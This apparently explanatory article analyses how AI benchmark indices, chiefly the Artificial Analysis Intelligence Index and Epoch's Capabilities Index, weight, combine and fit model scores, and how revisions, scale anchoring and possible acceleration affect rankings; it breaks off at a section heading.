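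If all tests rank the models identically, every sensible rule for combining scores gives the same order, and adding a weak model can't change it, but one test would have been enough to find that order. When tests disagree, as they do about A and B, the ranking depends on the units, the weights and which other models are included. This is a problem for measuring general ability, because disagreement between tests is a sign that a suite covers different skills. A stable ranking could mean that one model is better at everything, or that the suite tests much the same skill many times.

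*Position* (2026) argues that a claim to the best overall score needs evidence from individual tasks. It cautions that a low win rate can reflect conflict between tasks as well as a weak model. Both explanations could apply to the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. When version 5 launched in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points but, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), was the best model on only three of the nine tests. Five other models led the remaining six.

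### Gaming the ranking

A developer can also raise a model's rank by training it on a benchmark's questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to bribing voters, with the developer spending resources on each test to move one model to the top of that test's ranking. For every model on two real leaderboards, the paper calculates the smallest number of tests the developer would have to train it on for it to rank first overall.

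| Rule | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

These are the figures for the median model. With an arithmetic mean, a weak model can make up for small deficits on many tests by gaining 50 points or more on one. With win rates, the most it can gain from a test is first place on that test. The median score and majority voting did no better than the mean on BIG-Bench Hard, where training on half the tasks was enough.

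Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tests is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method can do it quickly for every possible leaderboard. They note that this offers little protection, since a developer facing a particular leaderboard may still find a good set easily.

Their calculation assumes that training on one test doesn't change the results on others. But a model trained on one algebra test will probably improve on similar ones, so cheating may take less effort than the table suggests. The calculation also keeps the rival models fixed, so it doesn't account for releasing a weaker sibling like model C. Mean win rate is the most resistant of the four rules to training on the test, but it can still be manipulated by releasing a weaker sibling.

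Pairwise ratings are vulnerable to selective reporting. Gordienko and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who describe in detail systematic gaming on Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good variants of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, it will be about 15 points too high on average, purely by chance. New votes would correct the error if the site discarded the old ones.

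They would not correct for a variant that won because voters liked its style. If the developer then releases a different variant to the public, as critics accused Meta of doing with Llama 4, the rating applies to a model that customers can't use.

### Inside the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted arithmetic mean. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, weights its four categories at 25% each, much like giving ten abilities ten points each.

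| Category | Test | Weight | Index points for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: 91 tasks from long office projects | 15% | set by rating |
| | AutomationBench-AA: 657 jobs in business software | 5% | 0.008 |
| | GDP.pdf: 100 questions on long professional documents | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: 132 changes to open-source software | 15% | 0.11 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 66 tasks at a command line | 10% | 0.15 |
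| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: 70 research tasks | 15% | 0.21 |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset: 40 physics problems | 10% | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience: 3,000 factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers | 0.003 for accuracy |
| | HLE-Diamond: 1,000 expert questions | 10% | 0.01 |

The last column divides each test's weight by its number of tasks. One physics problem in CritPt affects the index as much as 75 factual questions in AA-Omniscience. This may be reasonable, since solving a research problem takes more work than recalling a fact, but results on small tests depend heavily on which problems they contain.

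A model can improve on one part of AA-Omniscience while getting worse on the other. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. It reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 63.6%. With today's weights, the newer model would earn 8.1 index points from those results and the older one 8.4. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and earn the full 5 points for avoiding false answers.

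#### From Elo to a fraction

AA-Briefcase produces a rating, which the index has to convert into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000}$$

A rating below 500 counts as 0 and a rating above 2,500 counts as 1. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000, which converts to 0.25, or 3.75 of the 15 available index points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating when version 5 launched, 1,812, which converts to 9.8 points. A lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index.

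The rating combines three others, for task completion, quality of analysis and presentation. Language models judge all three. For each comparison of analysis or presentation, the company picks one judge from a panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to reduce the risk that a judge favours its own family of models. A separate panel of three older models checks whether the task was completed. The company fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, a variant of Bradley–Terry that allows for unreliable judges.

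When Fable 5.1 came out, its overall rating was 1,694 and Opus 5's was 1,685. Fable was 45 points ahead on analysis and 77 behind on presentation. A client who cares about polished slides might reasonably rank Opus 5 first.

Ratings of this kind drift as new competitors arrive. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work that was part of the index until October, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a rating of 1,818 in mid-June. The rating was 1,760 in the company's July report, and the September figures imply about 1,723. The likely cause is the new rivals and the refitted ratings, since nothing suggests that Fable 5 had become worse at office work. To keep this drift out of the index, Artificial Analysis fixes the rating it uses there for each model when it adds the model.

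Because of freezing, an index recalculated from a model's current ratings can differ from the official one (Raschka, 2026). The two agree for Mistral Large 4, whose scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions average to the official 26.0 after rounding. The 26.0 alone doesn't show that the model is about three times as good at the knowledge work tests as at the science tests, in so far as their percentages are comparable.

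Artificial Analysis also has separate indices for particular occupations, such as law, medicine and finance, which weight each capability by how often it comes up in that kind of work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to business knowledge and 30% to office tasks that a model carries out by itself. Frequency of use is a clearer basis for weights than equal quarters, but it is available only because each index is designed for a specific kind of user.

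### A wide spread acts like extra weight

The gap between two models on the index is the sum of their gaps on the individual tests, each multiplied by its weight. How much a test affects the ranking therefore depends on both its official weight and how far apart the models score on it. A saturated test has almost no influence on the order of the leading models, because they all get nearly the same score on it.

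FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science each have a weight of 15% in the index. Claude Opus 5.5 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 46% to 28% on FrontierCode and by 59% to 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science. The coding test therefore contributes 2.7 points to the 26-point gap between the two models, and the science test contributes 6.9, about two and a half times as much. Multiplying a test's weight by the standard deviation of its scores gives a rough guide to its influence across a whole field of models. A test with a weight of 10% and a standard deviation of 20 points has about the same influence as one with a weight of 20% and a standard deviation of 10.

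Scoring choices can change a test's implied weight even when its official weight stays the same. The physics test CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. On the other 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models also solve the 30 easy problems, their gap on the full test would be 6.3 points instead of 11. Leaving out the easy problems therefore affects the gap between these two models in the index as much as raising the test's weight from 10% to 17.5% would. The conversion formula for AA-Briefcase also affects its implied weight, since dividing by 1,000 instead of 2,000 would double the influence of every rating difference within the permitted range.

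Standardising the scores would make the official weights more accurate. For each test, an evaluator subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so all tests have the same spread. In the example of A and B, this produces a tie, because each is one standard deviation above average on one test and one below on the other. But the average and the standard deviation depend on which models are included. If C is added, A leads by 0.53 to 0.04, and if D is added, B leads by 0.53 to 0.13. Standardising therefore brings back the dependence on irrelevant models that the arithmetic mean avoids. Artificial Analysis keeps the raw percentages, so a model's index score doesn't change when another company releases a new model.

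### One model, several scores

The score can change when Artificial Analysis revises the index, which it did several times in 2026. The main revisions were:

| Version | Removed | Added | Score of Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | 64.9 |
| 4.1 (June) | IFBench (following instructions) | Harder versions of three tests | 60 |
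| 4.1.1 (August) | Older grading models | GPT-5.6 Luna as grader, updated customer support test | 62 |
| 4.2 (September) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | – |
| 4.3 (September) | A customer support test, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 50 |
| 5.0 (October) | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond | – |

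Fable 5's score fell by almost 15 points between the model's launch in June and version 4.3 in September. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 4 points higher than Fable 5 on version 4.1.1 and 3 points higher on version 4.3. The version changes therefore moved the score several times as much as the new model did.

Saturation was a main reason for the revisions. VentureBeat reports that leading models had mastered the tests that Artificial Analysis dropped. The top score fell from 73 to 50 with version 4.0, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis later removed IFBench and GPQA Diamond, also because of saturation.

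Artificial Analysis also wanted more realistic work and more private questions, which developers can't train on. In version 4.2 it doubled the share of the index that relies on private questions or answers to 40%, and in version 5 it raised the share to 60%. This makes cheating harder, but outsiders can no longer check those questions for mistakes.

Even a change of grader has some effect on scores. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced three of its grading models and updated the customer support test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

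If every model had lost the same number of points, the revisions would only have moved the scale. Four leading models did lose similar amounts between version 4.1.1 and version 4.3, according to figures from Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
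| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

The order at the top still changed. On version 4.2, in early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second, 4 points ahead of Sol. On version 4.3, later that month, Astra tied with Fable 5.1 at 53 and led Sol by 6 points. A buyer who wanted the highest score would have chosen Fable 5.1 on version 4.2, but on version 4.3 could have chosen Astra and paid 57% less per task.

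Much of the fall comes from harder tests. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. At a weight of 10%, this replacement alone lowered its index by 3.9 points. The old test was close to saturated and the new one separates the models better, with Astra at 59.1% and Sol at 39.9%, which supports the newer ranking to some extent. But saturation doesn't determine which test should replace the old one. Astra also had the best result on GDP.pdf, a new test of document reasoning, with 33.2% against 26.2% for Fable 5.1, and a different test of the same skill might have favoured another model.

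Version 5 widened the gap between the leading model and the best open model, a comparison that matters to policymakers, from 3 points to 12. Open models here are those from developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The new science test and HLE-Diamond account for 6.9 of the 12 points. The figure also counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its developer had not yet released the weights. The gap to the best model whose weights people could download was 26 points. A plot of the published gaps over time would show open models suddenly falling far behind in October, although most of the jump came from the choice of tests.

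Scores from different versions can't be joined into one trend line. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

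## Fitting models and benchmarks on one scale

A weighted average is fair only if every model takes the same tests, and over several years few do. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and testers have little reason to run new benchmarks on old models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only 19% of the 6,802 possible combinations. Averaging the available scores would favor models that took the easy tests.

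Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that pupils who sit different exams can be compared. Ho and colleagues adapted the method by treating models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of their paper. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product and links to its public code.

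### One curve for every benchmark

The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(C-D)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model should score 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 95% if it is three units above.

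The curve is flat at its ends, where a benchmark is too easy or too hard for a model. A model five units above the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 99.3%, and one ten units above has a predicted score of 99.995%, so the benchmark can't separate them despite the large gap in capability. The same thing happens at the bottom, where a weak model and a much weaker one both score close to zero.

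A model has one capability value on this scale but can score very differently on different benchmarks. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems for school students, and 19% on FrontierMath. The method attributes the gap to FrontierMath's greater difficulty.

### Comparing models with no test in common

An invented example shows how a third model connects two others:

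| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not taken |
| Model B | not taken | 50% |
| Model C | 88% | 27% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and set the easy test's difficulty at 0. A's score of 73% then puts its capability at 1, and C's 88% puts its capability at 2. C gets only 27% on the hard test, which is the score of a model one unit below the test's difficulty, so the hard test has a difficulty of 3. B gets 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3. B is therefore two units more capable than A, although B's only score is lower than A's. The formula predicts that B would get 95% on the easy test and A would get 12% on the hard one.

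This comparison depends entirely on C. If C's developer had trained it on the easy test's questions, and C would have scored 73% without that training, C's true capability would be 1. The hard test's difficulty and B's capability would then both be 2, and B's lead over A would be half as large. A's and B's own results would not reveal the mistake.

When the slopes are unknown too, one connecting model isn't enough. Even if the easy test's slope and difficulty are known, the two scores on the hard test would have to determine three unknowns: the hard test's difficulty, its slope and B's capability. A fourth model that took both tests would supply the missing information. For this reason, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

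### Fitting all the scores at once

A computer estimates the capabilities of all 179 models together with the difficulty and slope of each benchmark. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. This takes a few seconds.

The fit also includes a small penalty for large values. Without it, a model that scored 100% on everything would have an infinite capability, since a higher value would always fit slightly better. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the version that the index used until November 2026. This penalty is the sum of all the squared capabilities, difficulties and slopes, multiplied by 0.1/(M + 2B − 2), where M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. With the paper's numbers, raising one model's capability from 3 to 4 would increase the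 penalty about as much as missing one score by 5 percentage points would increase the fitting error.

The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 then corresponds to an expected score of 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5's capability of 2.65 to 93%. Using a different benchmark to set the scale changed their estimates very little.

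Once the scale is fixed, 253 parameters remain to be estimated from the 1,324 scores, about five scores per parameter. In cross-validation, which predicts scores left out of the fit, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell GPT-4 from GPT-5, but many leading models differ by less than this on any one test. Some of the errors follow a pattern by developer, which is relevant to whether one number is enough to describe a model's capability.

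The S-curve is a reasonable choice, but Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted the scores about equally well.

### The current index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Since November 2026, the index has used a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best estimate. The software draws thousands of sets of values for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and it draws sets more often when they explain the scores well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines a model's index score as its average capability over these draws. The middle 90% of the model's drawn capabilities form its credible interval. If the assumptions behind the fit are right, there is a 90% chance that the model's capability lies in that interval.

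The fit needs an assumption about how far scores stray from the curve. Epoch uses the beta distribution, which covers only numbers between 0 and 1. A bell curve would allow a score of 104%. Each benchmark has its own level of noise n, and the expected spread around a predicted score μ is

$$\text{standard deviation}=2n\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

If n is 10 percentage points, scores should vary by about 10 points around a prediction of 50%, 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%. This is realistic, because a model that should get almost everything right has little room to do better or worse. The beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch first changes scores of 0 to 0.001 and scores of 1 to 0.999.

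A model gets an index score only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with adjusted results of 97%, 95%, 93%, 60%, 55% and 40% would not qualify, because only three of them are in that range. If it also had a result of 70%, it would qualify, and the fit would use all seven results. The rule excludes models that Epoch has tested only on benchmarks that are much too easy or too hard for them.

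The index fixes its scale with two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, rather than with a benchmark. These two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. Intervals tend to be wider further from these two scores. In Epoch AI's September data, from before the change of method, the interval was 148.6 to 150.8 for GPT-5.1, 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5, and 85.6 to 103.4 for LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023.

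Part of the reason is that the distance between the anchors defines the unit. If new data showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 5% closer together than Epoch had estimated, Epoch would stretch the scale to keep them 20 points apart. A model at 170 would then move to about 172, even with no new results of its own.

Overlapping intervals can therefore exaggerate the doubt about which of two models is better. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol's interval of 158.7 to 164.4 overlapped with most of Fable 5's, but stretching the scale would move both models in the same direction. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) gives direct comparison of models as one reason for the new method. Each draw contains a capability for every model, so one can count how often Fable 5's is higher than Sol's.

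### What sets the weights

The benchmark weights in this index come from the fit and depend in large part on the slopes, whereas Artificial Analysis assigns the weights in its own index. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

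| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 on the index | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

As a model's capability index rises from 145 to 150, its score rises by 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 10 on WeirdML. An ARC-AGI score in this range therefore gives a more precise estimate of the model's capability. If both tests have 10 percentage points of noise, the error near the middle of the curve is about 5 index points for WeirdML and 2 for ARC-AGI.

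A statistical fit gives precise evidence more influence. Near the middle of its curve, a benchmark's weight is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\text{slope}}{\text{noise}}\right)^2$$

If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI therefore counts about seven times as much as WeirdML. For a model whose WeirdML result implied a capability of 150 and whose ARC-AGI result implied 145, the combined estimate would be about 145.6, compared with 147.5 for a plain average.

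The advantage of a steep slope disappears at higher levels. A model at 165 should score 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML. One more index point would add 0.3 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 1.1 on WeirdML. In the earlier least-squares fit, WeirdML would have been far more informative about such a model. The Bayesian fit partly offsets this difference because it assumes less noise near 100%. In both fits, a benchmark can have a large weight for one model and a small one for another, which a fixed table of weights would not allow.

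Noise here includes everything that pushes a score away from the curve, from chance to any skill that only that benchmark tests. Doubling a benchmark's noise cuts its weight to a quarter. A good test of an unusual skill would look noisy and get a low weight, because models' results on it would not follow their results elsewhere. Benchmarks that agree with the others therefore count for more in the index, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field.

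The fit also favours subjects in which models improve quickly. If developers concentrate on mathematics, scores on mathematics tests will rise quickly while the general index rises slowly, so the fit will give those tests a steep slope and therefore more weight. What developers choose to work on can thus affect what the index measures.

#### Counting the same thing twice

A model's estimated capability also depends on how many similar benchmarks are included. Suppose its mathematics test points to a capability of 160 and its law test to 150. With equal weights, the estimate is 155. If someone splits the mathematics test into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them separately, the estimate rises to about 156.7, although the model has answered no new questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark this way essentially doubles its weight.

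The Bayesian version may reduce the problem, because a half-length test is often noisier and noisy tests count for less. But if the model is better at mathematics than at other things, its scores on both halves will be too high for the same reason. The fit treats the two scores as independent evidence, so it would raise the estimate and narrow the interval around it.

Epoch runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, and six of the 13 are mathematics tests. Four of those six come from FrontierMath, because the index includes both the old and new versions of its two sections. A model with scores on both versions of a section has answered similar questions twice. Calculating the weights from data removes one kind of human judgement, but somebody still decides which benchmarks to include and what counts as a separate benchmark.

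### Weak points in the data

Very hard benchmarks are difficult to place on the scale because few models score well on them. Suppose the best model has a capability of 150 and gets 2% on a new test. The test's difficulty is about 169 if its slope is 0.21, but about 199 if its slope is 0.08. Scores near zero give little evidence of which slope is right. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecast of when models will master such a test could therefore give a date that is far too late.

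Scores on the same benchmark may also come from different setups. Epoch uses consistent setups for its own tests, but the results it collects from elsewhere generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. If a better scaffold raised a model's score from 50% to 70%, the model would appear to gain 4 index points judging by ARC-AGI alone, or almost 11 judging by WeirdML alone. To limit such effects, Ho and colleagues left out agents that developers had built for one particular benchmark. But when a model had results from several setups, they kept the highest, which favours models that people have tested in many setups.

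The fit uses each benchmark's average score, whereas item response theory normally uses the answer to each question. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but it enters the fit as one number per model, just like a test with 50 questions. An average also hides which questions a model got right, so two models that score 50% look identical even if one solved the easy half and the other made careless mistakes on easy questions but solved many hard ones. Ho and colleagues chose averages because many benchmarks publish nothing else, and they valued a wide range of benchmarks more than question-level detail.

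Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds a separate mathematics index from the answers to individual questions in several problem sets, including FrontierMath. Each question has its own difficulty and slope. This avoids the problem of splitting benchmarks, because dividing a set of questions in two doesn't change the questions. However, a large set of similar questions can still dominate the result.

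Developers may also train for particular benchmarks or publish only their best results. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing nine benchmarks on which a leading laboratory had published a score with ten on which none had. Models' capabilities were estimated to be 0.12 units higher on the published group, or about eleven weeks of progress at the rate the paper found. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result was not statistically significant. The test is weak, however, because a laboratory can publish a score without having trained for the benchmark, and a modest effect would be easy to miss with 19 benchmarks.

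Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so its index may understate how far those models lag behind the best closed ones.

### Measuring the speed of progress

Putting old and new models on one scale lets researchers draw a long trend line. Among models that were the most capable when released, Ho and colleagues found an average gain of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the index, so 0.55 units equal roughly 13 index points.

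The rate barely depends on any single benchmark. When Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks and repeated the fit 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 units a year. The starting date matters more, since including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42. Randomly removing benchmarks can't correct a bias that most of them share, such as the emphasis on mathematics and reasoning that Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

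Extending the line from late 2025 gives a capability score of about 4.4 by October 2028, compared with GPT-5's 2.65. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive. The same method would have slightly underestimated progress in the year after September 2024, because reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived at that time.

Ho and colleagues also used the scale to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. Within a family of models trained in the same way, such as Meta's Llama 2, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Any gain above that line should come from better methods. By this estimate, better methods add about 0.3 units a year, and the computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year to about a sixth of what it was. The uncertainty is very large. With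 the three Llama families they used, estimates of the yearly reduction in computation ranged from none to fiftyfold.

#### Has progress accelerated?

A sudden acceleration could be an early sign that AI systems are speeding up AI research. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect one, using simulated data in which the rate of progress doubled at a known date. When noise was moderate and the acceleration applied to all models, the method detected the change within two or three months. But in simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

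An alarm from this method is therefore weak evidence by itself. If real accelerations occur in 10% of periods and the method detects all of them, 1,000 periods would produce 100 correct alarms and 342 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag cases for further investigation.

On real data, the method detected a break in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues had set as the threshold for an acceleration. Using data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimated that the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

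Epoch's April 2026 report tested this more thoroughly on four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, compared the curve's predictions with what happened in the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

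On every measure except WeirdML, two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the results support an acceleration but don't establish its exact form or what will happen next. Reasoning models also arrived as models began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, and Epoch does not separate the effects of these changes.

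WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts per problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. The measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by reinforcement learning. Epoch cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. The index also tends to give more weight to subjects with fast progress, which is another reason for caution.

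By September 2026, Epoch estimated the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was already almost 5 points above that of the other models, a lead of about nine months at the slower pace. Estimates of the acceleration range from a factor of about 1.9 to 3. All of them indicate faster progress, but they are not independent confirmations because they rest on much the same benchmark results.

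All of these rates assume that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This follows from the assumed S-curve, not from any outside measurement. Someone who thinks the last few points are worth much more than the first could accept every score and still disagree about the size of the acceleration.

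Recent results have been at or above the trend. GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September was close to the line. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was higher than the trend before Astra predicted. Epoch's September line gave about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so the new model was at the very top of the expected range. Epoch had changed its method a week before the report, so some of the difference may come from the new fit.

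### Versions for one subject and for one laboratory

Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics results alone. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall performs as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 160.

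These scores can show that one company's models have become relatively better at mathematics than their rivals, but not whether models in general have improved faster at mathematics than at other subjects. If every model's mathematics results started improving twice as fast, the general fit would give the mathematics tests steeper slopes, and the mathematics scores would still rise at about the same pace as the general index.

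The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so a high general score is little direct evidence of a model's skill at cyber-attack, one of the abilities that governments worry about most. Epoch therefore runs a separate fit for cybersecurity, adding 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and estimating everything again with the older least-squares method. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a cybersecurity score from this fit but no general score.

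Anthropic has built its own version of the index and used it in assessing the risks of Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page in a set of online notes on that assessment, traces the method to Ho and colleagues' paper. According to the notes' entry on Epoch AI, Anthropic fitted the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. A laboratory can use private tests to cover skills that public benchmarks neglect, but outsiders can't see how many of those tests measure the same thing.

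Few models have scores on both the public and the private tests, so the two groups are only weakly linked, as A and B were when model C alone connected them. Anthropic's internal scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch's, and a model that scores 160 on one scale might score quite differently on the other. The ratio between two rates of progress is easier to compare because it stays the same when the zero point or the unit changes. If progress doubles in speed on one scale, it also doubles on the other. The ratio can still differ between two versions that contain different benchmarks, as it does in Epoch's own results for WeirdML and mathematics.

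## Whether one general ability explains benchmark scores

Epoch's index gives each model a single capability value and treats everything else in its scores as noise. This is workable because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. This resembles the pattern behind the g factor in people, but a general ability is only one of several possible causes.

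### From correlations to a factor

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports the correlations below, which cover 591 language models. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in WinoGrande it chooses which of two words completes a sentence. GSM8K contains school word problems, and the mathematics test combines MMLU questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics.

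| | GSM8K | Mathematics | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | | | 0.73 |

Factor analysis tries to explain such a table with an unobserved quantity, called a latent factor. It assumes that a model's score on test i, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

$$x_i=\lambda_i f+e_i$$

Here f is the model's level on the factor, λᵢ is the test's loading (how strongly the score depends on the factor), and eᵢ is the part of the score specific to that test. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.665 for HellaSwag, 0.872 for GSM8K and 0.917 for the mathematics test reproduce the three correlations between them. The squares of these loadings average 0.68, so the factor accounts for 68% of the variation in the three sets of scores.

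That proves little, since three loadings can match most sets of three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test, WinoGrande, gives a stronger check. Its correlations with GSM8K and the mathematics test both imply a loading of about 0.79. With a single factor, it should then correlate with HellaSwag at 0.665 × 0.79, or 0.53, but the actual correlation is 0.95. The two language tests share something beyond the factor, so one factor can't describe all four tests.

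Principal component analysis instead finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. For HellaSwag, GSM8K and the mathematics test, this first component accounts for 78% of the variation. That is ten percentage points more than the factor accounts for, because a component also includes variation specific to one test, such as the effect of an odd answer format. Even with three unrelated tests, the first component would account for 33% of the variation. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

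### The first studies

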